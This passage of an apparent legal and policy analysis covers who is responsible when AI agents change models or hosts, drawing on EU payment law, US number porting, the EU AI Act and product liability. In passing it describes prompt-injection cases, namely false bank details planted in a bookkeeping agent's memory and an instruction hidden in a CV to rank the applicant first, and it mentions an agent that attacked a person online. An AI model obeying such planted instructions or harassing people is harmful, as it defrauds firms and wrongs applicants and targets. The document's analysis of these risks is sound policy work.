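A phone number used to show which company's equipment served it. Once customers could keep their numbers when they switched carriers, carriers needed another way to direct calls, so they now share a database run by the Number Portability Administration Center. For each number that has moved, the database holds a routing code for the network now serving it. The caller's network looks up the code, usually in a local copy, and sends the call to that network. The record tends to stay accurate because calls are misrouted if it is wrong.

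A customer starts moving a phone number by asking the new carrier, which sends a request to the old one. The old carrier cannot refuse the request over an unpaid bill, although it can still pursue the debt. In 2007, the FCC stopped carriers from demanding long forms and let them ask for only four things to validate a simple request: the phone number, the account number, the ZIP code and a passcode if the account had one. Since 2010, FCC rules have given most carriers one business day to complete a simple move involving a landline.

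Easy porting also helped thieves, who could use a victim's account details to ask another carrier to take over the number, a crime known as port-out fraud. They would then receive the victim's texts, including security codes from banks. In a SIM swap, a thief gets the same result by persuading the victim's own carrier to connect the number to a different phone. The FBI received 320 complaints about SIM swaps from 2018 through 2020, with losses of about $12 million. In 2021 alone, it received 1,611, with losses of more than $68 million.

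The FCC responded on 15 November 2023 with rules requiring mobile carriers to securely authenticate a customer before moving a number to another carrier or SIM card, notify the customer of the request immediately, and offer a free lock that blocks such moves. Carriers must also investigate reports of fraud and help remedy it. The FCC set a compliance date of 8 July 2024 but postponed it a few days beforehand, pending a government review of the paperwork involved. The rules do not guarantee that a carrier will repay money stolen from a victim's bank account.

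### Four devices that could apply to agents

Four devices from these two systems could help with agents that move between providers.

| Device | Open banking in the EU | Phone numbers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A first payer | The customer's bank refunds first, then claims from whoever was at fault | None |
| Admission and insurance | Licence, minimum capital and compulsory cover | Carriers need authorisation to obtain numbers, but no comparable insurance |
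| A current record of who is responsible | Public registers of licensed companies | Shared database of the carrier serving each moved number |
| Authentication of the move | The customer authenticates each payment, not a change of provider | Identity check, immediate notice and free lock |

Open banking and phone number porting have advantages that agents lack. A bank account has a fixed holder, a payment leaves a record with an exact amount, and only one carrier at a time serves a phone number. An agent can run in several places at once and on private computers, and it can cause harm that is hard to price. Its operator may never deal with a licensed company.

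### Paying first for an agent's mistakes

Requiring a first payer works best when an agent's mistake is an unauthorised payment, because the bank is easy to find and can usually afford the refund. If an intruder stole the agent's credentials and emptied the account, the existing rules could apply much as they did in the €500 example. But here the bank might accuse the owner of gross negligence for giving the agent passwords, since PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep them safe.

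A deceived agent is a harder case. When the bookkeeping agent pays the fraudster, it uses credentials the firm gave it, for a purpose the firm approved. The bank would probably argue that the firm authorised the payment. Under the agreed EU text, a payment is unauthorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. The firm could argue that the fraudster did this by planting false bank details, but that might fail because the agent started the payment. Legislators could settle the point by stating whether general permission to pay bills covers a payment to an account planted in the agent's memory.

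Banks can also catch some of these payments beforehand. An existing EU check on euro transfers compares the recipient's name with the name on the account, and the agreed text would extend it to other credit transfers. The check could expose a fraudster who used a supplier's name with their own account number. But an agent might go ahead with the payment despite a warning, and businesses can opt out of the check for some automated payments.

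Even when the bank pays, it refunds only the account holder, so if the bookkeeping firm kept its client's money in the firm's own account, the client would have to claim from the firm. Shambaugh, whom MJ Rathbun attacked online, would get nothing from a rule like this because no payment was involved. A bank can refund €500 by the next day because the amount is known, but a court may take months to value damage to a reputation.

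Another company could act as first payer for agents that make no payments. For example, a hosting service could compensate people for deleted files, up to a fixed limit, and then claim the money back from the operator. Small developers would probably face higher fees, deposits or stricter contracts as a result. The host might also turn away customers whose agents it could not assess. This arrangement would not help people harmed by an agent running on a home computer, because there would be no host to compensate them.

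### Licensing and insuring agents

Licensing works in open banking because the bank controls access to the account. A budgeting company identifies itself each time it requests access, and the bank can check whether the company has a licence. PSD2 also lets the bank refuse access if it has good evidence of fraud. Agents have no single gateway like this, so an unlicensed agent can still send e-mail, publish a blog post or run code on its owner's machine.

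PSD2 covers only companies that provide payment services as a business. A hobbyist whose agent pays the hobbyist's own bills isn't providing a service to anyone. OpenClaw's developers only distribute software, so they probably wouldn't need a licence either. A company that hosts agents and starts payments for customers is much more likely to need one. If only hosted agents faced licensing costs, some operators would have a reason to run their agents privately.

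Licensing every developer would be a poor response, because a student with a useful open-source harness is unlikely to have €50,000 in capital and might struggle to find an insurer. William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed* reports that under the new EU rules, initial capital should reflect a provider's risk and the services it offers. Requirements for agents could be scaled in a similar way, with no licence for an agent that only drafts e-mails and strict requirements for one that pays other people's bills.

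A small developer could also work through a licensed company. PSD2 already lets a licensed company offer its services through registered representatives and makes it fully liable for what they do. A developer could build the agent and leave the payments to a partner with the licence and the insurance. The partner would charge for this and want some control over the product, perhaps including a veto over the agent's choice of models.

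An insurer would want similar control. Wei and colleagues found that some models are much easier to trick with hidden instructions than others, so a policy priced for a safer model would be too cheap if the operator later switched to a riskier one. The insurer could require notice before a switch or cover only a list of tested models. Either condition would make it harder to use an automatic fallback like the one in Hermes Agent.

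Insurance also lets banks trust outside companies. Under the agreed EU text, a bank is not allowed to check for itself whether the customer gave the budgeting company permission and has to accept the company's word. If the company was wrong, the bank can recover its money. A bank that accepted orders from an uninsured agent on the same terms might recover nothing.

### Keeping a current record

The phone database works because each number needs exactly one destination. An agent, however, can have two copies, and people can deal with either one without looking it up. The central agent registers that some people have proposed could therefore be out of date without anything visibly breaking.

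A record would be more reliable if it covered the agent's credentials, because a bank or e-mail provider must recognise a credential before giving access. The new EU text would require banks to give customers a similar record, in the form of a dashboard listing each outside company with continuing access to their account, the purpose of the access and the dates when the company used it. Customers could withdraw access at any time, and the bank would keep a record of withdrawn or expired permissions for two years.

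If the bookkeeping firm used a hosted agent, the dashboard could name the hosting company but would not name the model, so the host would still need its own log of when company B's model replaced company A's. The dashboard would also not show an agent that logged in with the firm's own password, because the bank would mistake the agent for the firm. Giving agents separate credentials would solve this. It would also make copies easier to handle, because the same person would be responsible for every copy using a credential, and the bank could stop them all by cancelling it.

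Small developers could probably afford this if banks and other services offered separate credentials in a standard form. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a public list of everyone who runs an agent would expose people who have done nothing wrong. The phone system avoids this by recording only which carrier serves each number, while the carrier keeps the customer's name in its own files. With a similar record for agents, Shambaugh could have found out which hosting company to contact, and a court could have ordered that company to identify the operator.

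### Checking the move itself

The FCC's checks protect a phone customer because the number cannot move until the carriers act. No company has to act before someone copies an OpenClaw folder, and an operator who wants to avoid blame could skip any check built into open-source software.

The checks could still protect an operator from a thief. If a hosting company keeps the agent's memory, it can confirm any export request, notify the operator through a separate channel and offer a lock on exports. If the thief copies the agent and its memories anyway, a bank could keep the copy out of the account by making the agent's credential work only on the approved machine and asking the owner to approve any new one.

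The agreed EU text contains a similar protection for banking apps. When someone remotely activates an app on an existing account, the bank must authenticate the customer, notify them immediately and wait four hours before enabling the app. The customer can shorten the delay or opt out of it. A similar delay would be reasonable when an agent with access to money moves to a new host, but it would prevent a backup model from taking over promptly when the main one fails, unless the operator could approve the backup in advance.

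Companies can also abuse security checks to keep customers. American carriers cannot keep a number because of an unpaid bill, and the agreed EU text lists obstacles that banks may not create for outside companies, such as requiring an extra registration. Hosting companies would need similar limits if they had to check an agent's move. A small harness developer could add an approval screen cheaply, but running identity checks and answering fraud reports at all hours would cost much more. Banks and large hosts are better suited to those duties because they already have customer accounts and support staff.

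## The EU AI Act's roles applied to a moved agent

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, assigns duties by role, and someone can take on a new role by changing an AI system. Replacing an agent's model could therefore shift duties from one company to another, whereas European payment law specifies in advance which party must refund a customer. Most of the AI Act's duties are about preventing and investigating harm, while other laws cover compensation for victims.

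### Providers, deployers and models

Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that sells a customer service agent is a provider, and a shop that uses the agent is a deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

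The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. These providers must document how they developed and tested the model, and share the information that other companies need to build on it. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since the Act uses "provider" for both the company behind an agent and the company behind its model, it is clearer to call them the system provider and the model provider.

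According to AAIF, an industry foundation for open agent standards, a company that adds its own instructions, memory and tools to someone else's model can be the system provider of the resulting agent. The model provider's compliance work does not cover that agent.

Two exclusions matter for people who run agents at home. The Act places no deployer duties on someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It also exempts free and open-source AI systems, unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have to meet the transparency rules. Open-weight models can qualify for lighter documentation duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk. A company that builds a high-risk agent with OpenClaw still has full duties under the Act, even though OpenClaw is free and open-source.

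### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before most of them were due to apply, but left the main transparency duty in place.

| Duties | When they apply | Effect on a moved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Since 2 February 2025, with new bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026 | The bans apply whichever model the agent uses |
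| Duties of model providers | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Each model provider answers for its own model |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 | The duty continues after a swap |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The new model's output needs marks too |
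| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 | Logging duties and the rules on changing roles start then |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | The same |

For now, the Act therefore requires more of the company that trains a model than of a firm whose agent screens job applicants. The Commission has begun to use its powers over models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. But its capacity is limited because the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

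It is less clear whether system providers must report serious incidents yet. Article 73, which requires these reports, is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The most natural reading is that nobody has to file these reports yet, although the Omnibus does not explicitly settle the point.

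### How Article 25 moves the provider's role

Under Article 25, a deployer or another outside party becomes the system provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

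The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help its successor. The European Parliament and Council specified in the Omnibus that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

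Anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system provider that sets out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If a firm built a high-risk agent from OpenClaw and an open-weight model, OpenClaw's developers would probably not need an agreement with the firm, but the lab that released the model would. A lab seems unlikely to sign one with every business that downloads its weights. Under the Omnibus, breaches of these cooperation duties can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

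Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out an ambiguity between the two sets of duties. A company that has ruled out high-risk changes to its system does not have to help a new system provider. But it might still have to help as a supplier if someone uses its system as a component of a high-risk one, because the supplier rule has no equivalent opt-out.

### Why a memory file does not make anyone a model provider

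An operator who modifies a model can also become a model provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

If a model was trained with 10^26 operations, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. A company that fine-tuned it with 5 × 10^24 operations, 5% of the original amount, would normally stay below that threshold. If the company could not find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines would instead set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same company would exceed it. A lab that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make its customers more likely to count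 as model providers.

Adding a memory or persona file involves no training, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The operator's training total is therefore zero, which is below any threshold, however long the file is.

Even training a model on an agent's memories would rarely come close. Engineers often estimate training at six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the model) for each token of text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a million tokens of notes, that gives:

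6 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 6 × 10^17 operations

The threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 is about 55 million times higher.

The test is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used to make a change and ignores the effect on behaviour. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank changes from simple prompts, through supplying a model with documents, up to fine-tuning and distillation. A persona belongs near the bottom of that scale, yet they observe that it can significantly alter a model's output. They propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks. A persona that encouraged harassment could count if higher risk were enough by itself, but if a modification had to meet both parts, the file would still fall below the computing threshold.

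A good reason to keep persona files out of the model rules is that millions of people who write instructions for a chatbot could otherwise owe the Commission technical documentation. The rules for high-risk systems suit these files better, because they can apply to changes that involve no training. Schnurr lists revised system prompts, new data sources and changes to the harness among the changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance. A note telling a hiring agent to prefer applicants who "fit the team" could be a substantial modification of the agent, though it would not make the note's author a model provider.

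### A hobbyist changes models in OpenClaw

A man in Spain who uses OpenClaw to manage his family's calendar and email switches it from Claude to Kimi. The switch is not a substantial modification, because that concept applies only to high-risk systems. He also has no deployer duties, because his use is personal.

Someone could argue that he assembled a new AI system and became its provider. The personal-use exclusion mentions only deployers, and the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Calling him a provider would be an odd result for a family calendar, and it would matter little in practice, because most duties of system providers apply only to high-risk systems.

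The transparency duty could still matter if the hobbyist's agent writes to strangers. System providers must design an agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and the open-source exemption does not cover this duty. The OpenClaw project seems to fit the role of system provider better than he does. But software counts as placed on the market only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and a project run largely by volunteers could dispute that its supply is commercial.

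Nobody has to keep the logs of an agent run for personal use. If European law had applied to MJ Rathbun and a court had accepted that the "social experiment" was personal, the operator probably would not have broken the Act's logging rules by deleting the machine.

Nobody would have to report an incident as a system provider or deployer either. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents involving that model, but it can only report those it knows about. After the swap, Anthropic would not see the agent's requests, and neither would Moonshot if another company hosted Kimi.

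His legal position changes if he owns a café and asks the same agent to rank job applicants. That use is professional and on the Act's high-risk list. From December 2027, he could become the system provider by giving his calendar assistant this task, even if he kept the same model.

### A firm changes the model in its hiring agent

A retailer buys an agent that ranks job applicants. The vendor has carried out a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. In 2028, the retailer switches the agent to a cheaper model from another lab.

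The switch is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either changes the agent's purpose or affects the agent's compliance with the high-risk requirements. The purpose is still to rank applicants, so the answer depends on whether the switch affects compliance. Schnurr suggests checking for new functions that create risks and for significant changes in accuracy, bias or robustness.

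Security could decide whether a model swap counts as routine maintenance. A hiring agent reads documents from strangers, and an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank them first. Wei and colleagues found that such instructions succeed far more often on some models than on others. A swap between two models with similar results might be routine maintenance, but a swap to a much more vulnerable model would be hard to describe that way. The retailer cannot tell which kind of swap it has made without testing the agent.

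If the modification is substantial, the retailer becomes the system provider and needs a new conformity assessment. The vendor must hand over its documentation. The opt-out from this duty covers systems that someone turns into high-risk ones, so the vendor probably cannot rely on it for this system, which was high-risk from the beginning.

The vendor could have prevented the problem by assessing the agent with several models and listing them as planned alternatives. Schnurr notes that system providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. Listing tested models would be a sensible way to allow migration, but a clause permitting "any comparable model" would defeat the purpose of the assessment. Such a clause might go unchallenged for some time, because vendors of hiring systems can normally do the assessment themselves.

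Replacing the model can also end an exemption for older systems. Under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that starts selling its hiring agent earlier in 2027 could therefore keep selling it without complying until it makes such a change. Replacing the model might count as a significant change, which gives the vendor a reason to keep an outdated model that is easier to trick.

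A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the system provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs have to help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, so a good log would show when the model changed. AAIF recommends storing the model and policy version with each action. Six months may be too short. An applicant whom the agent rejected in January might not suspect discrimination until September, by which time the retailer could lawfully have deleted the record.

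The system provider must report a serious incident, generally within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents can include breaches of anti-discrimination law. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the system provider, and then the authorities. After a swap, the retailer and the vendor may disagree about which of them is now the system provider, and each could wait for the other to report.

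Changing the model can change the regulator. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other systems. A lab that sold a hiring agent based on its own model would report incidents to the AI Office, but if it then moved the agent to a competitor's model, it would generally report to a national authority. An investigator looking for a pattern of incidents across the move would have to combine records from both.

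### A hosting service offers a choice of models

A hosting service that runs agents for businesses and lets each customer choose among models is probably the agents' system provider if it sells them under its own name. A customer that uses one of the agents at work is a deployer.

For ordinary office tasks, picking another model from the menu is not a substantial modification and triggers few duties. For a high-risk agent, switching models is not a substantial modification if the host assessed each model in advance, because the customer is using the system as planned. If the host later adds a model it has not assessed, the host may be the one making the substantial modification, since it offered the option.

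Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer turns a general agent into a hiring tool. The customer seems to become the system provider by changing the agent's purpose, unless that purpose already included hiring. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that an AI system's intended purpose can include high-risk uses if its provider markets it for almost anything. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not exclude them if the advertising promotes them. A host that shows an agent sorting CVs on its home page could be the provider of a high-risk system even though its contract bans hiring.

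The host usually controls the most useful logs, including those that show which model handled each request. A customer must keep the logs it controls, but these might contain only final answers. It should therefore get a copy of the full logs before moving to another host, particularly if its account will close. The party that counts as the system provider reports serious incidents. For a high-risk agent, the host would also need a written agreement with the supplier of every model it offers, which is a reason to offer fewer models.

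### Official guidance on agents

The European Commission has addressed AI agents in several documents but has not created a separate category for them. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may affect it. Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

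*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission also published guidelines in July on the transparency duties. According to AAIF, the guidelines name agents as an example and require a notice at the start of the first interaction that the person is dealing with an AI. An agent that communicates only with other machines does not need to give this notice. Shambaugh already knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI, so the notice would not have given him new information. It does not identify who runs the agent or which model it uses.

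Nugteren explains in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission would assess an agent's linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A firm could not avoid the rules by using one company's model to summarise CVs and another's to rank the summaries.

Guidance on replacing a model is still missing. In June 2026, the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Schnurr wants them to clarify whether a vendor that replaces the underlying model has made a substantial modification.

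### Whether the existing roles are enough

The Commission's answer on definitions implies that regulators can apply the present roles to agents. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives this position some theoretical support, although it is about general-purpose AI, not moved agents. Teichmann argues for dividing duties according to who controls a system, who can foresee harm, who benefits and who can act. On that basis, model providers should deal with general risks, and companies that adapt or use a model with those in their own setting. Teichmann wants clearer guidance and technical standards within the existing structure.

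Applied to a moved agent, this is close to Reed and colleagues' test of knowledge and control, and it fits the retailer's case well. The retailer chose the new model and could have tested it, and no new legal role is needed to explain why it should have.

Other specialists doubt that the roles fit. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system might not cover an agent's autonomous actions. Schnurr's narrower concern is that Article 25 assumes somebody decides to give a system a high-risk purpose, whereas an agent with broad access to a company's files could begin comparing job candidates as one step in a larger task. Schnurr wrote the analysis for CERRE, a research centre whose corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft,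 supported or contributed to the series. Those companies have an interest in a narrow reading of the rules, but the problem with unplanned purposes does not depend on their view.

Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft, argues that the Act treats modification as a single event, whereas an agent with a memory can change a little every day. A hiring agent might pick up a recruiter's preferences over a year, even if no single note in its memory is significant. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small changes add up to a substantial modification. Regulators could adopt this remedy without creating a new role.

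Nugteren's other objection is more serious for agents that use several companies' models. Each company sees and reports only its own part, so the full sequence of events may not appear in any single report. Better access to logs would help but might not be enough. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which AI systems with access to the logs of failed multi-agent tasks identified the responsible agent only 53.5% of the time and the step where things went wrong 14.2% of the time. AI has improved a lot since then, but this analysis still depends on someone having kept the logs.

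The critics are right about reporting, but the Act seems to lack guidance for the retailer and the host more than it lacks a role for them. The larger gap is in how it covers agents that are not high-risk. An agent that writes code, publishes a blog or answers e-mail can do considerable harm, yet the Act does not require anyone to log its actions or report what happened.

Nugteren discusses proposals to classify sufficiently autonomous agents as high-risk, whatever their purpose, and suggests also considering whether an agent acts without a prompt and how sensitive its tools are. Under this approach, a company's agent that can send payments unprompted would count as high-risk. A hobbyist running the same agent at home would still have no deployer duties unless legislators also narrowed the exclusion for personal use.

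## Product liability and negligence when a moved agent does harm

The AI Act's roles determine who must test an agent and keep its logs, but people the agent injures also need compensation. In Europe, a new law treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if they were careful. In the United States, injured people rely mostly on negligence and state product liability law. These rules work fairly well when the company that sells an agent changes its model, but less well when the user moves the agent to another model.

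### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that a business first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or a company's servers. The directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs) list AI systems as an example of software and treat AI system providers, as defined in the AI Act, as manufacturers. A company that sells an agent under its own name is also a manufacturer, even if other companies built every part.

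A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after the sale and how other products are likely to affect it. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The seller of an agent therefore can't escape liability just because memory has changed the agent since the sale.

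An agent's model probably counts as a component of the product, as does a memory service that the agent needs for part of its job. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer, provided the manufacturer supplied the component or agreed to its use. A manufacturer does not agree to a component's use by making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid the component.

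Persona files are harder to classify because the Directive does not treat information as a product. A persona file published online is probably only information, but a company that loads the file into an agent it sells is responsible for how the agent behaves.

### What changes when the model does

Replacing a model can be a "substantial modification", which makes the agent a new product. If product safety law has a test for substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. An assistant launched in 2025 could come under the new rules if its seller made such a change in 2027. The ten-year limit on claims would also restart.

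A seller that replaces the model cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the original sale. If an outside company makes a substantial modification without the seller's agreement and then supplies the agent commercially, that company becomes a manufacturer too. It can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect. A clinic that changed only the model could therefore argue that a false memory caused an injury, though the patient could reply that the new model should have checked the memory.

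### Getting evidence from a company

An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when companies hold the records. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile a new document, such as a readable timeline of the agent's memory changes. If it refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

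The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules have two weaknesses for agents that move. The duty to disclose applies to defendants, so an injured person may have to sue a former model provider to get its records, unless national law offers another way. The duty also covers only evidence the defendant has, so the presumption for failing to disclose may not apply if a company has already deleted a log under its normal policy. A separate presumption can help if the product lacked logging that safety law required, but the AI Act's logging rules are not in force yet.

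### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). At least four of the 27 have therefore finished, and others may have done so in the autumn.

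Austria was late, as its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. But courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where possible, and the state may have to compensate people for losses caused by the delay.

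The national laws will also differ slightly. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland plans to keep excluding that defence. Reed Smith also reports that draft laws in Finland and Sweden might make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions about defects and causation.

### Losses the Directive does not cover

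Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination on their own. If an agent deletes the only copy of someone's family photos, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them. A firm whose bookkeeping agent pays a fraudster has no claim under the Directive, because the firm is not a natural person and its loss is purely financial.

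The Directive does not cover reputational harm either, so Shambaugh could not have used it to claim for the damage MJ Rathbun's attack did to his name, although a medically recognised psychological injury might have qualified. The Directive leaves claims under other laws intact, so people in his position can still sue for defamation.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, so OpenClaw's volunteer contributors are probably safe from these claims. But a company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells is liable for defects in OpenClaw's code, even though the company did not write it.

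Liability for open-weight models from commercial labs is less certain, because a product can be commercial even if it is free. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial unless the data is used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky, a software maker and not a lawyer, suspects that a business connection matters more than whether the software is free. On that view, a lab that gave away a model to attract customers to its paid service could be liable for the model's defects.

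### A wrong allergy and a €60,000 loss

Suppose a German company launches a health assistant under its own brand in January 2027. It rents model A from lab A and pays another company to store the assistant's memories. In February, Anna, a user in Munich, tells the assistant in writing that she is allergic to ibuprofen, but model A records an allergy to penicillin.

In April, the seller replaces model A with lab B's model B. In June, Anna asks what to take for a bad cold. Model B receives only the penicillin entry and recommends a branded remedy that contains ibuprofen. Anna doesn't recognise the brand and takes it. She has a severe reaction that costs her €15,000 in treatment and €35,000 in lost earnings, and her claim for pain and suffering is worth €10,000.

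Anna's best claim is against the seller, because it is the manufacturer and a health assistant that confuses two allergies is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. She can show the court her original message, the false entry and the recommendation. If the technical details are still too difficult to prove, she can ask the court to presume the rest.

The seller might reply that the assistant gave Anna information, which is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper column was not a defective product, even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But Anna's complaint is that software recorded her words wrongly and then acted on the error. It should succeed more easily than a complaint about a printed article, though courts have not yet settled when AI advice counts as a product.

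The table shows the likely position of each company.

| Company | Evidence it may hold | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The conversations, versions of the memory, the date of the swap and any tests of model B | Liable for the full €60,000 |
| Memory service | What it stored, when it stored it and which software sent it | Not liable if it stored the entry as it arrived |
| Lab A | The February request and reply, if it kept them | Possibly liable if model A was defective |
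| Lab B | The June request, including the false entry, and its reply | Probably not liable |

The memory service's log can help trace the error even if the service did nothing wrong. If the log shows that the service received "penicillin" in February, the error came from model A or the seller's harness. If it shows that the service received "ibuprofen" and the entry changed later, the service may have corrupted the record or mixed up two users.

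Lab A could argue that any general-purpose model occasionally makes mistakes, so one error does not prove a defect. It could also blame the seller's design, because a health assistant should ask users to confirm their allergies. But lab A's liability would not automatically end when the seller stopped using model A, because the false entry dates from when model A was part of the product. Lab A's part could be hard to prove if the lab kept February's text for only 30 days.

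Lab B has a better defence because its model received a false fact and gave an answer consistent with it. That defence would fail if the entry had correctly said "ibuprofen" and model B had ignored it. It would be weaker if model B had the original conversation in its input and overlooked that it contradicted the entry.

If a stranger had used a security defect to hack the assistant and plant the false allergy, the seller would still owe Anna the full amount, because a third party's misconduct doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

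### Who pays when several companies are liable

If the court finds both the seller and lab A liable, Anna can collect the full €60,000 from either one. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. If the court holds the seller 70% responsible and lab A 30%, the seller would bear €42,000 and lab A €18,000. If the seller is bankrupt, lab A must pay Anna all €60,000 and may never recover the seller's share.

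Anna can be paid without first working out each party's share of the blame. But unlike a bank customer with a guaranteed refund, she may have to win in court first. A court could also reduce her award if she was careless. If the box clearly warned people allergic to ibuprofen and the court reduced her claim by 20% because she ignored the warning, she would receive €48,000.

The Directive also helps people who cannot find the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, an injured person can claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If nobody responsible in the EU can be found, the injured person can ask the distributor to identify someone. A distributor that fails to name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month becomes liable. Online marketplaces have the same duty only if they lead consumers to believe that they, or a trader under their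 control, supplied the product. The three-year deadline for suing does not start until the injured person knows, or should know, whom to sue.

None of this would have helped against an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who used free software on a private machine and sold nothing.

### If Anna moved the agent herself

If Anna chose the new model herself, her legal position depends on how the seller let her choose it. If she picked model B from the seller's menu, the seller remains liable for the result because it had agreed to that model. If the assistant instead let her connect any model, the seller could argue that it had only made the connection possible. It would still be responsible for defects in its own software, including the part that saved the wrong allergy.

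Anna could also have exported her memories from the first assistant and imported them into a competitor's. The competitor could expect its assistant to receive memories from other chatbots, so a court could ask whether a safe health assistant would confirm an imported allergy before recommending medicine. The first seller would argue that the exported list was only information and that the company had lost control of how anyone used it. Anna could answer that the error happened inside the first seller's product, before the export. The first seller's argument is stronger here than in the original example, because another company's product gave the advice.

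Anna's own conduct would also matter more. If the competitor showed her the imported entry and she approved it without reading it, a court could reduce her compensation.

Her case would be weakest if she ran OpenClaw at home and switched the model herself. OpenClaw's developers are probably exempt, and no company sold her the complete agent. She could still sue lab A or lab B, because a model can itself be a product, but she would have to show that the model was defective, not just that her combination of parts failed. She could recover nothing for the same mistake that entitled her to €60,000 when a company made the move.

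### Negligence and product liability in the United States

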